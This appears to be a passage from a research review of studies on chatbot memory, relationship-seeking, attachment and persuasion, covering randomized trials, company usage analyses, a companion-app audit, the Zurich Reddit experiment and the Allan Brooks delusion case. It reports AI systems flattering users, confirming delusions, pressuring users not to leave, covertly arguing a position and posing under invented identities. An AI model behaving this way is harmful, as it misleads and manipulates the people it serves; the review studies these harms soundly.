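Attachment and trust can take weeks to develop, and an assistant with memory has nothing stored in its first conversation with someone. Researchers therefore have to bring the same people back to the same chatbot. The most useful trial for judging the effects of memory is the four-week one by Kirk and colleagues, who randomized whether the model could access each person's earlier conversations.

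### How the four-week trial worked

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model every weekday. Half chose from a menu of emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half from a menu of UK policy debates, in which the model always argued for the proposal. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups.

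In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Comparing the two studies gives some idea of what repeated sessions add. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so this comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons within the four-week trial.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how strongly the model sought a relationship. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software multiplies by a chosen strength and adds to the model's list. If one of the model's numbers is 3.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, a strength of +0.5 changes the 3.0 to 3.2, and a strength of −1 changes it to 2.6.

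The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Each participant's model ran at one of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model was cold and formal at negative strengths, while at positive strengths it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user.

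Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but users can easily override them. In simulated conversations, asking models to change their manner shifted those with written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and steered models by less than 0.25 points.

As well as changing the model's manner, the vector may have made it agree with people more, which could explain some of the effects of relationship-seeking. On tests of sycophancy, the model scored 37% at a strength of −1.5 and 89% at +1.5, although the trial used a narrower range.

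### Enjoyment faded while attachment persisted

The table shows average effects on 100-point scales. The first column of results compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones. This sets a friendly model against a deliberately cold one, so it probably overstates the effect of making an ordinary assistant friendlier.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with political ones |
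|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

In the first conversation, people found the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the friendly models, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging.

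Attachment did not fade in the same way. On average, participants with friendly models were 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with more relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that wanting had separated from liking. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may partly have been a reaction to the trial ending. Participants' sense of being understood also fell by about 1.7 points a week over the month.

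A behavioural test gave more mixed results. At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, compared with roughly 28% of people who had talked to the model only once (estimated from an odds ratio of about two). But participants with friendly models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of these, 16% felt more negative towards the model afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for models at other levels of friendliness.

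The researchers classified each person by whether their enjoyment and their sadness rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly model, it was about one more for every 11, compared with people who discussed political topics with a cold one. The classification counted any rise or fall, however slight, so "dependency" is too strong a word for many of these people.

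Emotional topics increased reliance much more than a friendly manner did. This is partly because the measure of reliance includes acting on the AI's advice, and someone who spends the week debating planning law gets little advice to act on.

### Wellbeing and beliefs about consciousness

After a month, people who talked to a friendly model had about the same emotional and social health as people who talked to a cold one. The difference in emotional health, which mainly combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health, based on loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 and not significant. Friendly models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month.

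People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations didn't necessarily do harm, because compared with people who had only one session, the political group had improved and the emotional group was about the same. Discussing politics may have been mildly good for people, or the two studies may have attracted slightly different participants.

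Friendly models had larger effects on what people thought AI was. Participants rated them 14.5 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, but on average still saw the AI as more of a tool. They also rated AI assistants in general as seeming 11.0 points more conscious. On questions about whether AI really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure or pain, the difference was 4.9 points. A month after a single session, this last difference was only 0.9 points and not significant, so the change in belief apparently required repeated contact.

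### Why moderate friendliness had the largest effects

Most of these effects did not keep growing as the vector got stronger. Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. People may not accept a machine that claims to have had a difficult childhood. Incoherent replies probably don't explain the drop, because 297 people in an earlier study found the model about as coherent at +1 as at the other strengths.

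This explanation is plausible but untested, since the vector strengthened jokes, displays of emotion and claims of experience all at once. The average could also peak at a middle setting that few individuals preferred, if the strongest setting delighted some people and repelled others. Before the trial, 56% of participants across both studies leaned towards human-like AI and 44% were more sceptical of it.

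Attachment peaked at a level of relationship-seeking close to that of commercial models. The researchers had another AI model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at a strength of 0.28, and scores had been rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. If people respond to these models as they did to the steered one, making assistants somewhat more relationship-seeking would increase attachment, and going much further would reduce it.

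### What memory added

For participants in the memory group, GPT-4o summarized each day's conversation and combined the daily summaries every week. The summaries recorded facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the AI had given, and anything it had said about itself. From the second day, software inserted these summaries into the model's context window with an instruction to use them. For the other participants, the model started each day with no record of earlier days' conversations.

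People clearly noticed when the AI had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, the memory group gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or to their emotional or social health. With memory, people rated the AI 2.98 points closer to a friend and AI assistants 4.53 points more conscious, about a fifth and two-fifths of the effect that a friendly manner had on each rating.

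The trial was large enough for its null results to be informative. About a thousand participants used an AI with memory, and about a thousand used one without it. The comparison of emotional and political topics, which also split the participants in half, had a margin of error of about 2.3 points for measures such as feeling understood. If the memory estimates are similarly precise, the trial would probably have detected an effect of 4 points but could easily have missed one of 1 or 2 points.

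Kirk and colleagues suggest that friendliness can create an illusion of memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a friendly model rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them than the others did. This illusion could shrink the measured effect of memory, because some people in the no-memory group felt remembered anyway. But it can't be the main reason for the null results, because the groups with and without memory still differed by about 50 points on this rating.

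A better explanation may be that the average combines very different conversations. Memory could matter to someone who would otherwise have to explain again that her father has died, but hardly matter to someone debating energy policy with a cold model. If memory made the AI seem 4 points more understanding in emotional conversations and had no effect in political ones, the average would be 2 points, too small for the trial to detect reliably.

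### What a month of short conversations leaves untested

Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. Some people spend that long with a companion app in a day. The model also had only a few weeks of summaries by the end of the trial, whereas an assistant that someone has used for two years may have notes on several jobs and relationships.

The schedule probably also made memory less useful, because people who had talked to the model the day before could easily remind it of what they said. Memory may be more useful after a gap of several months, when the user has forgotten the details as well. And because participants had to return to their assigned model every weekday, the trial couldn't show whether memory makes people come back more often or keeps them from switching to a competitor.

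A model newer than Llama-3.1-70B might use the same summaries more skilfully, for example by linking this week's problem to a similar one from last month, but it might also use them to flatter the user more.

### Five days of relationship advice

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind tested memory directly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

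The main results agree with the four-week trial. As the days went by, returning to the same chatbot made people feel closer to it and find it more competent and useful. These increases were about the same in all three groups, whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. The average closeness rating was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without any personal information.

A few smaller differences appeared. People whose model had memory revealed more about themselves as the week went on, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the group without personal information, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In a final task, the AI helped participants think of unusual uses for a household object. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more on average when the ideas were plausible,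 but no more when they were impossible.

If these differences are real, memory makes people slightly more open and slightly more receptive to reasonable advice without making them gullible. But Akbulut and colleagues treated both differences as exploratory and did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so either could be due to chance. Other exploratory results point the opposite way. After five days, the memory group was less inclined than the group without personal information to say that seeking advice or care from chatbots is acceptable.

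On the first day, people in the memory group were less willing to take the model's advice, even though it had nothing to remember yet. Their model differed from the impersonal one only in its instructions to personalize its replies, so those instructions apparently made the advice less welcome, perhaps because the model's replies sounded too familiar when it knew nothing about the person. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a model that seems to know them before it has built any rapport. That could be true of the questionnaire group, but it can't explain the memory group's reaction.

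### Voice, companion apps and emotional support

A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied the chatbot's format and the type of conversation, but not memory. Its 981 participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) write in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the trial found format and conversation type influenced emotional dependence and problematic use. However, the trial's revised abstract reports no significant effect of either on these outcomes, on loneliness or on contact with other people.

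The clearest pattern in that trial was that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more social attraction to it were also more dependent on it. Neither finding establishes cause, because the researchers did not control how much people used the chatbot or how they felt about it. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

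In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group, though, a difference had to be fairly large, around 0.4 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial also tested Replika as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

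Some participants reported that Replika had affected their relationships with family and friends. These participants tended to see it as more human-like, and people who wanted company or support at the start were more likely to see it that way. Guingrich and Graziano measured the size of the impact as each rating's distance from neutral, so someone who found Replika very harmful would get the same score as someone who found it very helpful. The finding may identify the people most affected by a companion, but it doesn't show whether they were better or worse off.

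A relationship with an AI may also depend less on shared history than we might expect. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. These people had chosen to use companions and may bring the same expectations to any chatbot. Still, their views began to change after only a few conversations, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't need long-term memory for people to start seeing it as they see their companion.

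Memory played a larger part in a trial of an emotional-support agent called PAIR, reported in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 24 adults. Nineteen completed the 14 days, with 1,093 sessions between them. Each evening, a model wrote up to 150 words about the person's recurring concerns, their corrections and which kinds of advice had helped. PAIR used these notes in later conversations. The trial had no comparison group.

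People's mood improved by about half a point on a nine-point scale during a session. It rose by 1.3 points when they started feeling bad and fell by 0.1 when they started feeling good. Much of this could have happened without PAIR, because very good and very bad moods tend to drift back towards normal. Ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Memory may have contributed, but so may practice, since several participants said they had learned to phrase things so that PAIR understood them.

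The interviews are more informative about memory than the ratings. One participant was surprised that PAIR recalled a small detail mentioned once, a week or two earlier. Another had told PAIR about going straight home after work and feeling inactive. This participant then started visiting a café instead, and PAIR later recognized this as a good change. But 12 of the 19 said that PAIR had forgotten something they had told it, and nine said that their corrections did not last or that they had given up making them. Even after one participant corrected it, PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current.

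These failures may be another reason why memory has had such small average effects. If an assistant sometimes pleases people by remembering and sometimes irritates them by forgetting or getting things wrong, these reactions may largely cancel out. Better memory could then have a larger effect than any of these trials found.

### Studies that followed beliefs

The trials so far mainly measured feelings. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset about opinions, and contains the conversations of the 770 Italians mentioned earlier. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large) in four weekly sessions of ten exchanges.

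*Talk2AI* can't show how far the conversations changed anyone's mind, because it had no control group. Participants also rated how much their own opinion had changed, so the ratings depend on how well they remembered what they thought before. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, so those who found the conversations annoying or pointless may well be missing.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this study did not give the models a position to defend. The researchers told them to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. They do not describe passing earlier conversations to the model, so it probably started afresh each week. The dataset is therefore most useful for studying how people argue with an AI over several weeks, and who reports being influenced.

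A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for longer but did not repeat the persuasion. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade or legal markets in kidneys, using utilitarian, moral-duty, emotional or narrative arguments. All four types changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect. With all four types combined, some change remained after 18 weeks.

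The study does not show that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments, because the strategies did not differ reliably in how persuasive they were. One effect can fall below the threshold of significance while remaining close in size to another that stays above it. People who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, but accurately remembering its argument made no difference. An assistant that mentions an earlier conversation might keep that memory vivid, but the study did not test this because its chatbot had no earlier conversations to mention.

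### Memory, repetition and a persuasive goal together

Among trials with real users, an eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, has come closest to combining all three. They built a general assistant with web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the persuasion began. People who already used another AI could bring a document in which that AI described their preferences and past conversations, which was then included in the new assistant's context window.

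For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other participants used the ordinary assistant, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, but that doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the argument because they were assigned to that group, opinions moved by only about 0.09 points.

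The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. This makes it less likely that small nudges add up to a large change, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone had a full persuasive conversation every week. The passages about basic income were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Familiarity did not make the covert arguments powerful either. During the first four weeks, average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. People who trusted it at that point changed their views somewhat more than people who didn't, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The experiment can't isolate the effect of memory, because people in every group could import their history. Kirti and colleagues did compare different kinds of memory, but in a sales agent that talked to the same fictional customers year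 after year.

Kirk and colleagues have probably already collected better evidence. In the political half of their trial, the model argued for a policy every weekday, participants rated their support before and after each conversation, and half of the models had memory. Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity with the model. The researchers left the results on influence for a separate paper.

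Those results could show whether a model with memory becomes more persuasive than one without it as the weeks pass. They may be less informative about repeated persuasion on a single subject, because participants chose from 25 topics and could argue about a different policy every day.

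## Records of real use and experiments in the field

In the trials described so far, researchers set the timetable and usually the subject. Company records show what people discuss with an assistant when nobody has asked them to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several analyses of these records. To protect privacy, they mostly had language models, rather than people, classify the conversations, so the reported rates depend on how well those models detect loneliness, flattery or delusion.

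### How much of the use is emotional

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered about 4.5 million conversations. Automated classifiers labelled 2.9% of them "affective", meaning the user sought personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

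These figures can be consistent with the UK survey in which a third of adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, because the survey counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who asks Claude about work 199 times and about a breakup once would count as an emotional user in the survey, although only 0.5% of their conversations were emotional. Claude is also not sold as a companion, so other products may have higher rates.

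People's language became slightly more positive between the start and end of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because people describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to study how emotional use varies between people. They used a language model to answer up to 25 questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed lonely or the assistant used a pet name. They focused on about 6,000 English-speaking heavy users, each among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day.

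Even in this group, most people showed most of the emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average is therefore a poor description of the people most likely to become attached.

Over periods of up to three months, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but they increased in a small group of people. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

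The study also compared heavy users who had and had not written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT about the user and how to reply. Emotional cues were about equally common in both groups. This is weak evidence about personalization, because users chose whether to write instructions. Voice mode could also use ChatGPT's memory, so any effect of memory can't be separated from other influences.

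In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Speaking may make people more emotional, or people may choose voice when they want company.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. These figures imply about 1.2 million people a week.

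The true number could be quite different, because when something is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of what even an accurate detector flags. Suppose that 0.10% of users are attached and the detector catches 80% of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them would not be attached. OpenAI warns of this problem and expects its estimates to change.

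OpenAI also announced that an update had reduced ChatGPT's undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure measures how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own guidelines and doesn't show that fewer people became attached. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o in difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 42%.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

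In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

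About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Milder problems of the kinds studied appeared in one conversation in 50 to 70, according to the news site The Decoder. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users and rarely from Claude inventing facts. In the worst cases, people said they were being followed or had a divine mission, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and they built further claims on its answer. The usual persuasion experiment can miss this amplification of existing beliefs.

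In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, they had acted on Claude's words in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it. These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report regret. But a transcript cannot show whether someone would have reached the same belief without Claude.

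Sharma and colleagues also estimate that 76,000 conversations a day could seriously distort users' beliefs. They applied Claude's rate to an assumed 100 million daily conversations, so the figure is an illustration rather than a count of people affected.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

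In the rated conversations, the problems also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

In some conversations, users who treated Claude as a romantic partner had written their own "memory files", with names, anniversaries and a shared history, to preserve the relationship between sessions. These users created this memory because they were already attached. A study that simply compared people who use memory with people who don't would therefore overestimate how much attachment memory causes.

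Companies could avoid this problem by giving a new memory feature to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with those still waiting. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a belief or relationship from one chat to the next.

Sycophancy is also more common in personal conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to find about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, judged that Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy was about twice as common when the user had pushed back against Claude's view.

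A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as the older model in relationship conversations chosen to be difficult. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older model changed its answer under pressure, while the newer one maintained that the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. More information about a user can evidently make a reply more candid, although here all of that information came from the same conversation.

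Both studies used Claude models to classify Claude's conversations, so the classifiers may miss the same flattery that Claude missed when replying. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, a classifier can meet that standard and still rate a moderate case as severe, so the rates for severe cases are less certain than the 95% figure suggests.

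### How companion apps answer goodbyes

In their audit of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues used simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the user and sent one of several prepared goodbyes. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged every reply, with very high agreement. They started a new account or conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier chats. The results therefore show how the apps respond to users with no chat history.

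Talkie used emotional pressure in 57% of its replies, almost as often as PolyBuzz, while Replika did so in 31% and Character.ai in 26.5%. The most common tactic, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Only 16% hinted that there was more to say, although this tactic kept people talking longest in the later experiment. An app carefully tuned to keep users from leaving as long as possible would presumably use that hint more often.

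De Freitas and colleagues attribute the pressure to the apps' commercial aims, because Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used it. That is plausible, but Character.ai hosts millions of user-created characters, and some of the pressure in their messages may come from how users described them.

Pressure at the moment of goodbye can affect only people who say goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 Flourish conversations and 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In some of the longest conversations, more than half of users said goodbye, so this pressure mainly reaches the most engaged people.

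### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to comments they find persuasive. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

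The team described its method and results in an unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best.

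| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it unauthorized. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, but their review evidently did not exclude invented identities. Users had come to debate other people, and nobody had asked for their consent to take part in research or to have a model guess their ethnicity.

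Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning.

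Outsiders can't check these results without published data, but the abstract allows some rough tests. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that were later deleted. If people who were not persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusions would inflate the AI's success rate. If the three groups were about equal in size and none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate.

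The exclusions therefore probably don't fully explain the AI's advantage, but the invented identities make that advantage hard to interpret. An author may have given a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor because of the claimed experience rather than the argument.

The personalization result is easier to interpret because it compares two versions of the AI. Personalized replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. With about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error is roughly 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. Still, the result is consistent with the small effects of demographic information in paid experiments. The information used for personalization came from public posts, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that remembers someone's savings and fears.

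### What it costs to reach a voter

The Reddit users were not paid for their attention, but they had asked strangers to argue with them, which most people do not ask of a political campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the cost of both reaching people and persuading them.

In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers then tried to recruit people for chatbot conversations and divided the cost of each conversation by the 5-point effect.

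| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon quotes the published range as $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, though this may not affect their vote.

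Chatbots look cheaper than adverts in the table largely because Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts would have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had asked about adverts. With the median answer of 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

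The chatbot figures may also be too low. The Meta estimates count anyone who typed a single message, but of the 102 people who did so for payment, only 73 typed a second message. Counting only those 73 people raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

The paid Meta advert reached 8,253 people, but fewer than 1% of them had a conversation of at least two messages. Prolific has only about 110,000 active US users, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. These numbers support Simon's argument that attention, more than persuasiveness, will limit AI's influence. He expects the same limit to apply to beneficial uses, such as helping people quit smoking.

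### When people already use the assistant

An assistant that people consult every day already has their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Chen and colleagues calculated that generating a conversation cost about 5 cents and that recruitment made up nearly all the remaining cost. If recruitment were free and the effect stayed at 5 points, the cost would fall to about $1 per persuaded voter.

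But the company that runs an assistant can't easily interest its users in discussing a particular policy, even though it can reach them cheaply. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, many people never gave the assistant a chance to argue about basic income, and opinions hardly changed.

The limit matters much less when users raise the subject themselves. Someone who asks which laptop to buy, or whether to leave a partner, is already paying attention and wants an answer. The bookshop experiment, in which most people chose a promoted book, is closer to this situation than to a political campaign.

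Memory could make an assistant more useful to an advertiser or campaign by showing which users care about a subject. It could also lead to more conversations, if people prefer an assistant that knows them. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but point out that maintaining long relationships would cost a campaign a great deal.

### Political, commercial and fraudulent uses

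Hackenburg and colleagues briefly cite reports that some political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI systems to exchange messages with the public. They don't estimate how many people these conversations reached or persuaded, so this is evidence that campaigns are trying the technique but not that it works. They also don't say whether the systems used memory or chat history.

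How companion apps make money is better documented. When De Freitas and colleagues audited them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, and all the audited apps except Flourish sold premium extras. Longer conversations can therefore bring in more money, even if the character never recommends a product. The audit measured how often apps pressed users to stay, but not how much they earned by doing so. Because it used only new accounts or conversations, it also can't show whether the apps use what they remember about a person to make the pressure more effective.

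Evidence about fraud is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could help scammers, who until now have needed many human workers, but this is a prediction rather than a record of use. The company studies are little help. Sharma and colleagues, for example, removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so their rates leave out people who openly used Claude to plan a deception. Scammers would usually talk to victims on a messaging or dating app, so an AI company's records would not show whether the deception worked.

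## Case reports, lawsuits and the responses to them

Case reports describe people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months before a delusion, a hospital stay or a death. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, in which lawyers select the facts that help their clients, so most claims about the role of memory are still allegations.

### A mathematical discovery that wasn't one

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario who let others read his chats. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and process his feelings after his marriage ended. He had no history of mental illness.

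On 6 May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi and suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil". Over the next three weeks, it convinced him that his theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments, and that he had to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and began checking for a black van before he left the house.

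The *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), filed on Brooks's behalf, puts his use of ChatGPT at over 300 hours in 21 days. That is more than 14 hours a day, though it may include time spent waiting for code to run. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange exceeded a million words. Brooks wrote only about 90,000 of them, according to *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* (Mach, 2025).

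Brooks had doubts throughout. His lawyers count more than 50 occasions when he asked for a reality check and ChatGPT reassured him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's classifiers on one conversation with over 200 replies. They flagged 86% of the replies for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks he was unique, though the rates differed between conversations.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery on 24 May, when he described it as a hypothetical in a new chat with Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to 0%. Using a chatbot with no record of the theory did not by itself guarantee a sceptical answer. Days earlier, Brooks had asked Gemini a more leading question, and it had replied that such a theory, if it worked, would show almost unprecedented genius.

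### What memory could have contributed

Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT stored his values, beliefs and interests and used them to write replies that would appeal to him, which increasingly reinforced his delusions. Their account of his conversations quotes many replies but no stored memories. The closest evidence of one is a reply that lists his skipped meals and his calls to security agencies, but he could have mentioned these in the same conversation. At one point the complaint also defines memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is different from storing information about a user.

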